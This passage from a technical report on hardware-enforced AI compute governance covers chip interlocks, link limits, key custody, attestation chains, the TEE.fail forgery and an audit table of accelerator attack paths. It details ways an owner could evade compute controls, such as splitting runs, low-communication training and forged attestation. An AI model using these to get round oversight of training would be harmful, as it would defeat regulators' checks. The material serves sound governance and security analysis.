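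A third method is to build a system from several smaller models. Some language models already contain many "experts", separate networks that each handle certain inputs. If the experts exchange little data during training, a guarantee processor can't easily distinguish one expert from a complete small model. Petrie and colleagues reply that a system made of smaller experts should perform worse, and that an authority could set its limits low enough to allow for this. They would also require developers to report the purpose of each run, so that a regulator could look for many similar runs at once. Both measures make splitting less attractive, but they require human judgement and can't be enforced by the hardware alone.

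### Limits on links between chips

Another approach restricts communication between chips, regardless of the job's content. Large training runs need many accelerators that exchange data quickly. Under a "fixed set" rule, a chip could communicate at full speed only with an approved group of others. One proposal would keep traffic with chips outside the group below 1 GB per second, while an H100's direct links to other GPUs carry up to 900 GB per second.

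Low-communication training weakens this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 GB. Sending it over one link at the proposed limit takes 20 seconds, less than 1% of a 38-minute interval between exchanges.

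The limit would have more effect on a larger model. A copy of a trillion-parameter model is 2 TB and would take 33 minutes to send over the same link, nearly the whole interval. But developers could compress the data, use several links or exchange results less often. The taxonomy found no published analysis of what speed would prevent the largest training runs while still allowing ordinary scientific computing. According to the taxonomy, it is also unclear whether low-communication methods can keep up with leading models.

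In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, alongside FLOP limits, offline licensing and restrictions on which models a chip can run. But they call the long-term usefulness of such networking limits increasingly questionable.

FlexHEGs could enforce a fixed set by encrypting communication instead of limiting its speed. Each guarantee processor would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's direct links would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. The FLOP log would also travel with the data at any speed, so slow communication wouldn't by itself hide a run among chips that all had interlocks.

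### What exists now and what is only a design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Its ratings come from a review of published work and take the more cautious view where sources disagree. These are the ones most relevant to restricting an owner:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Export controls, physical inspections, cloud providers' refusal of customers, reporting rules for large training runs |
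| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, attestation with commercial TEEs, limits on cluster size outside the chip |
| Needs research and development | FLOP counting on the chip, flexHEG verification, embedded off-switches, licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Bandwidth limits inside the chip, joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

Nothing in the first row makes a chip reject an unapproved job. The closest match to job authorisation is joint approval of individual training runs, which is in the last row because no prototype exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it only measures the accelerator's power use from outside.

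The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure FLOP. The taxonomy rates this as the weakest option against a hostile owner, because NVIDIA designed the counters for finding faults and firmware can access them. Since Blackwell, GPU TEEs have supported jobs on several GPUs within one server, so the taxonomy is out of date where it says that they don't support multi-GPU jobs.

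New hardware would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG components to the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. They propose firmware licences and replacement network cards as faster but weaker steps. Petrie and colleagues concede that the full system may arrive too late, but argue that the research would still improve the security of model weights.

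### Who holds the keys

An embedded off-switch concentrates a great deal of power in the authority's private key. A thief who copied the key could sign unlimited licences without touching a chip. Destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips, because no one could renew their licences. Petrie proposes keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware, requiring several parties to use it together and storing encrypted backups in different places. He would also give each batch of chips its own key to limit the damage from one theft.

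Each backup of the key protects against loss but gives a thief another target. A stolen key would also be hard to replace, because Petrie fixes the public key in the circuit so that nobody can alter it after manufacture, and the authority can't withdraw it from chips already in use. Mixing block types with independent keys would help, because a thief would need all the keys.

The authority could misuse the scheme, for example to punish a rival country or favour a domestic company. Sharing the decision among governments reduces this danger but can't remove it. If three out of five governments must sign a licence, any three can eventually shut the chips down by refusing. If all five must sign, any one of them can do so. If one signature is enough, each government can approve whatever its own companies want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore treats remote disablement as politically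 speculative even where engineers could build it.

Petrie and colleagues offer two other safeguards. The first is a permanent list of uses, such as running approved models or working in small clusters, that would continue to work without a licence. Because the list is permanent, nobody could reliably correct a loophole in it. The second is to use flexHEGs only for verification, so that the owner could break a rule but not hide it. This gives the authority no new power to disable chips, but it also means the hardware could not stop a dangerous job in progress.

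Owners may also worry that the licensing circuit leaks their data. Every licence request sends out random numbers (nonces), which an observer can't distinguish from encrypted secrets. Petrie puts the traffic at about 10 KB, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 KB per round. Either amount is tiny compared with a large model's weights, but enough to carry a password or an encryption key out of a data centre with no other connection.

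### Laws and products in late 2026

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026, US congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As Eastland describes it, the requirement concerns smuggling and would not make a chip check whether an authority had approved its job.

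The location check can use the same kind of secret key as attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A licensing authority could later require such a check before renewing a licence, which would turn location tracking into a restriction on use.

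The industry's position on feasibility has been inconsistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said NVIDIA staff had told him that chip tracking was feasible. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. NVIDIA then announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

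The Chip Security Act may not require any change to the chips at first. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". Rehman has no legal training, and the final text may differ. Under that version, the first requirements would begin within a year of the act becoming law. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not become compulsory for about four years.

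## Judging whether a binding holds

To judge a supplier's claim that an accelerator runs only authorised jobs, a customer or regulator should first list every way to influence the device, because one unguarded path can make the protection on all the others useless. The supplier also has to name the attacker that the claim covers. Evidence that a hostile operating system can't reach the registers is of little use to a regulator worried about attacks by the chip's owner.

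### The paths into the device

| Path | What an attacker could do with it | Evidence that it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Control registers | Start a job or change an address | A list, taken from the finished design, of everything that can reach the registers, plus failed writes from everything that shouldn't |
| Command queues | Change a command after its approval | Only the job's owner can write to the queue's memory, or the device authenticates each command |
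| DMA | Read or overwrite another job's memory | The permitted ranges, the name of whoever can change them, and failed requests just outside them |
| Links to other devices | Move commands or data around the host's filters | A report from every linked device, and protection on every link |
| Interrupts | Make a program read an unfinished result | A trusted component delivers them, and the driver also checks the done bit |
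| Reset and clock | Erase keys and counters, or cause errors | Only a trusted component controls them, and old approvals fail after a reset |
| Firmware updates | Replace the code that performs the checks | The device verifies signatures, refuses old versions and reports the version it runs |
| Debug ports | Read memory or change registers directly | The maker disabled the port permanently, and attempts to connect to a production chip fail |
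| Reconfiguration | Remove a filter or move a register | The settings stay locked until a reset, and the device reports them |

A block diagram is weak evidence that a chip's registers are protected, because the finished chip may differ from the diagram. El-Hadedy gives the address map that the design tool generated for the tested version of WADJET. The map confirms that the gate is the processor's only route to the accelerator, and the processor's second port into the programmable logic is off. Outsiders can't get such a map for a closed product, but they can probe the product itself. Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall this way, measuring what share of the control registers it blocked. This test can find exposed registers, but it doesn't establish what an attacker could do with them.

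Firmware is easy to overlook when judging a binding. On Arm's Mali GPUs, the ordinary operating system's driver loads the firmware for a microcontroller inside the GPU. *FAARM* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate that firmware, reports that StrongBox, CAGE and similar designs neither attest it nor prevent an old version from being loaded. An attacker can also swap the firmware between the check and the load. Wang and colleagues cite a recent attack in which malicious microcontroller firmware could steal or alter data protected by an accelerator TEE. CAGE's check of each task doesn't cover the firmware that handles the task afterwards.

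Servers have another path, through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can reach the GPU's settings through it. An inventory that covers only the main processor and the PCI Express link would miss this path.

The clock matters because running a chip too fast can cause the same kind of error as disturbing its voltage. Software can change both clock speed and voltage on many chips, so an attacker may not need physical access. Debug ports need similar care. Attestation reports from Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines show whether the host may debug the virtual machine, but that setting doesn't cover a physical port on the accelerator.

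### How attestation works, step by step

Attestation can supply some of this evidence remotely. For a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, a sound procedure looks like this:

1. The customer's verifier, the program that judges the reports, sends a fresh nonce.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for the session.
3. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs a report. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip, and the GPU derives its signing key from a chain of identities that starts there.
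4. The virtual machine hashes the nonce, the session's public key and the GPU's report together.
5. The processor's trusted component puts this hash in its own report, next to the measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, and signs the result.
6. The verifier checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, confirms that neither manufacturer has revoked them, compares the measurements with the expected values and recomputes the hash.
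7. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the secrets, such as the key to the model's weights, so that only the holder of the session key can read them.

The hash in step 5 ties the reports to each other and to the present session. An old report contains the wrong nonce, and one relayed from another virtual machine contains the wrong session key. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's report has 64 bytes for data that the virtual machine chooses, which is exactly the size of a SHA-512 hash, so designers hash longer material first.

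Real systems follow this pattern with variations. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that places NVIDIA's report inside Intel's and repeats the challenge with a new nonce each round. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, puts the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine. Arm splits the processor's report into one for the platform and one for the virtual machine. The platform's report covers the public key that verifies the virtual machine's report, so a verifier can detect a mismatched pair (Sardar, Fossati and Frost, *Attestation in Confidential Computing*).

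The tie between processor and GPU is weaker than it appears from the signatures, because the processor signs a hash without checking what it stands for. The verifier therefore has to trust that the software in the virtual machine got the GPU's report from the GPU it uses. That is reasonable if the measurement shows the right software, but the evidence that the GPU belongs to the system then depends on the processor's report being genuine. In slides on their survey, Wang and colleagues list the missing tie between a GPU's report and its user as a weakness, because somebody else can misuse the report.

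### What a valid report can't show

The measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial state, so an approved program has the same measurement whether it later loads a permitted model or a forbidden one. A new nonce proves that the report is recent, but not which model the program has loaded.

Intel and Arm provide extra registers to which software can add fingerprints while the virtual machine runs. A program could record each job there for the verifier to check. However, the verifier would have to trust the program to record every job, since an omitted job would leave no trace in the report.

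Wang and colleagues argue that protecting individual GPU commands, as Graviton does, isn't enough for AI, because a hostile host could still insert or reorder the steps of a model. This seems too harsh, since Graviton uses a counter to prevent that within a channel. Their argument is stronger when one company supplies the model and another the data, because a single channel key can't represent both. They recommend a workflow based on GuardAIn, a design for Huawei's accelerators, in which each party has its own key and protects both its programs and the order in which they run, so the accelerator can check the sequence as well as the commands.

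An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is or who holds it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that attestation certifies which code is running but not where, although its protection assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) similarly criticises confidential virtual machines for implicitly trusting a cloud provider that the report doesn't identify.

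Finally, a valid report can describe a configuration that doesn't protect everything. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for example, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but notes that equipment to read NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to get. A verifier therefore has to check which mode the GPUs are in as well as their signatures.

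### TEE.fail and forged reports

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone forge the processor's signature. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster: TEE.fail* that they tapped the memory bus of servers with current DDR5 memory and extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign a report for any software on any computer, even with no TEE running.

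The forged processor report also defeated GPU attestation, without breaking NVIDIA's signature. The researchers took a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. This worked because the forgery had removed the only assurance that the GPU belonged to the machine doing the work.

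On an AMD Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence against this type of attack in place. They don't report forging AMD's attestation, so they demonstrated only the theft of a customer's secrets there.

Chuang and colleagues tapped a server's memory for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. This low cost is the most troubling part of their result, and an auditor who had dismissed the threat as a laboratory exercise would have to reconsider.

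Neither AMD nor Intel promised a repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier exclusion of such attacks. Intel lists the Xeon 6 family, which supports direct device assignment, among the affected platforms. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel told the researchers that it can't correct this on existing processors with a microcode update.

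The manufacturers' position is consistent with their documentation, but it leaves customers dependent on the building's security. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a verifier accept reports only from specific processors it knows are in safe places, so that a key stolen from any other processor is useless. They also suggest that the verifier ask for evidence of location. Rezabek and colleagues propose tying the virtual machine's report to a separate security chip in the same server, so that an attacker can't combine a trusted data centre's evidence with a machine elsewhere.

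Both precautions work for a customer who trusts the data centre's operator. They are much less useful to a regulator who suspects the operator, because the machine's owner can tap its memory even when the machine is where the evidence indicates.

### Tests, proofs and red teams

A test shows how a system behaved on the inputs that somebody tried. El-Hadedy's gate released none of 12,600 altered jobs. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance p of succeeding, the largest p still compatible with this result at 95% confidence would satisfy

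(1 − p)¹²⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/12,600, or about 0.00024. For the 2,100 repeated jobs the same calculation gives 0.0014. El-Hadedy warns against reading these figures as an attacker's chance of success, and rightly so. An attacker doesn't pick attempts at random but looks for the case that the tests left out.

Tests are better at showing that a working system survives rejected jobs. El-Hadedy sent another 5,880 bad requests while a trainer was using the accelerator to update a model. The requests didn't change the trainer's stored weights, counters or logs, and training continued with the next approved job.

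A formal proof covers every input, but only for the circuit in the proof and under its assumptions. WADJET's proof covers only the gate. If an engineer later switches on the processor's second port and connects it to the accelerator's registers, software can start any job through that port, even though the gate's source code is unchanged and all 33 properties in the proof remain true. To rule this out, a reviewer needs separate evidence about the wiring of the whole chip, covering every component that can issue a request and every address it can reach. That evidence must also match the loaded configuration.

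Size limits what a proof can cover. The solver checked WADJET's gate in about 15 seconds. By contrast, Wang and colleagues count 1.4 million lines in NVIDIA's open kernel driver, which has full control of the GPU. Only 9,612 of those lines implement confidential computing, but a bug anywhere in the driver could matter. Intel's TDX module adds 35,000 lines. For software this large, a buyer has to rely mostly on review, testing and the supplier's record of fixing faults.

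A red team, a group hired to break the system, can look for attack paths that are missing from the inventory. One successful attack refutes the security claim for that version and puts an upper limit on the cost of an attack. TEE.fail did both, though it was the work of academic researchers rather than a hired team. A failed attempt shows only that the team did not get in with the time, money and access it had, so a report that omits those conditions is nearly worthless. For an off-switch or a sealed enclosure, the team should have several chips to destroy, because a hostile owner would have them too.

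### Evidence in the published designs

The survey that Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 shows how much of this evidence researchers have produced. They searched Google Scholar for combinations of accelerator and TEE terms and stopped at the 200th of more than 20,000 results because most later ones were irrelevant. They kept designs that used a TEE mechanism to protect at least one accelerator, and included academic papers only if they described the protection of the accelerator's work in detail. After following citations in both directions, they had 51 designs, 41 of them from 2022 or later.

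The designs fall into three types, according to where the controlling component sits. Host-type designs, such as CURE, put it on the processor's side. Accelerator-type designs, such as Graviton and the H100, put it in the device or in extra hardware beside it. Mixed designs, such as TDX Connect, divide the work between the two.

| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Host-type, accelerator-type and mixed designs | 16, 31 and 4 of 51 |
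| Access control that uses the accelerator or hardware beside it | 32 of 51 |
| Access control that uses processor firmware | 12 of 51 |
| Access control that uses the bus | 9 of 51 |
| Designs that don't rely on a processor TEE for access control | 9 of 51 |
| Designs exposed to physical attack because some memory or link lacks encryption | 30 of 51 |
| Designs that need changes to the platform's hardware | 34 of 51 |
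| Designs that need changes to the accelerator's software | 33 of 51 |
| Designs with published source code | 12 of 51 |
| Accelerators without any attestation support | 34 of 44 |

The access-control counts overlap because most designs combine several methods.

The last figure is a poor estimate of what a buyer would find in a new data centre, because the 44 accelerators are the ones that researchers used or simulated, and 18 of the 34 without attestation are NVIDIA products, including gaming cards from 2010. It is still a fair criticism of the research, because a prototype on a device without attestation can't demonstrate that a customer would detect a fake. In the survey, only accelerators from Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had complete attestation. Another seven devices, mostly FPGAs, had some support that the researchers added themselves.

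The shortage of source code is a bigger obstacle for an auditor. For 39 of the 51 designs, outsiders have to take the paper's description of the implementation on trust. And since two-thirds of the designs need different hardware, a customer usually can't install one on an existing server and test it.

### A worked audit of three designs

The table below applies the inventory to CURE, to a PCI Express accelerator in a confidential virtual machine, and to WADJET. The claim is exclusive assignment for the first two and job authorisation for WADJET. The attacker controls the ordinary operating system or hypervisor but can't touch the hardware. The PCI Express example assumes that device assignment is fully supported and that the link-encryption flaws of December 2025 have been repaired.

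"Closed" means the design blocks the path. "Assumed trusted" means the claim depends on a component or person whose good behaviour the design doesn't check. "Open" means that the attacker can use the path, or that nobody has yet shown that the design blocks it.

| Path | CURE | PCI Express accelerator | WADJET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control registers | Closed by the enclave identifier | Closed while the interface is locked and running | Closed, since the gate is the only route |
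| Command queues | Closed to outsiders if the queue is in the enclave's memory | Closed to outsiders by private memory | None, because a job is a list of register writes |
| DMA | Closed by the range at the device's port | Closed by protected translation or page ownership | Addresses closed by the approval; contents open, so software can replace the weights |
| Links to other devices | Closed, since devices can reach only main memory | Open unless every linked device is attested and every link protected | Closed by the address map |
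| Interrupts | Assumed trusted, because the monitor handles them | Open, because the hypervisor can delay or forge them | Open, because untrusted software receives the done signal |
| Reset and clock | Open until the monitor is shown to control both | Reset closed, because it ends the assignment; clock assumed trusted | Assumed trusted in the design, open in the prototype |
| Firmware updates | Assumed trusted, with no attestation by the accelerator | Assumed trusted, though the report identifies the version | None in the accelerator |
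| Debug ports | Assumed trusted | Assumed trusted, because the maker has to disable them | Assumed trusted |
| Reconfiguration | Assumed trusted, because the monitor can rewrite the filters | Closed, because a change to locked settings stops the interface | Assumed trusted in the design, open in the prototype |

Some open cells matter more than others. A customer with one GPU can ignore links between GPUs, and a driver that checks for completion in protected memory can tolerate a forged interrupt. By contrast, WADJET's register path is closed only while something else protects the FPGA's configuration. An auditor should therefore reject the claim for the prototype as built. The auditor could accept it for a product that keeps reset, clock and configuration in TrustZone's secure world, if the authority needs to control only the commands, not the weights.
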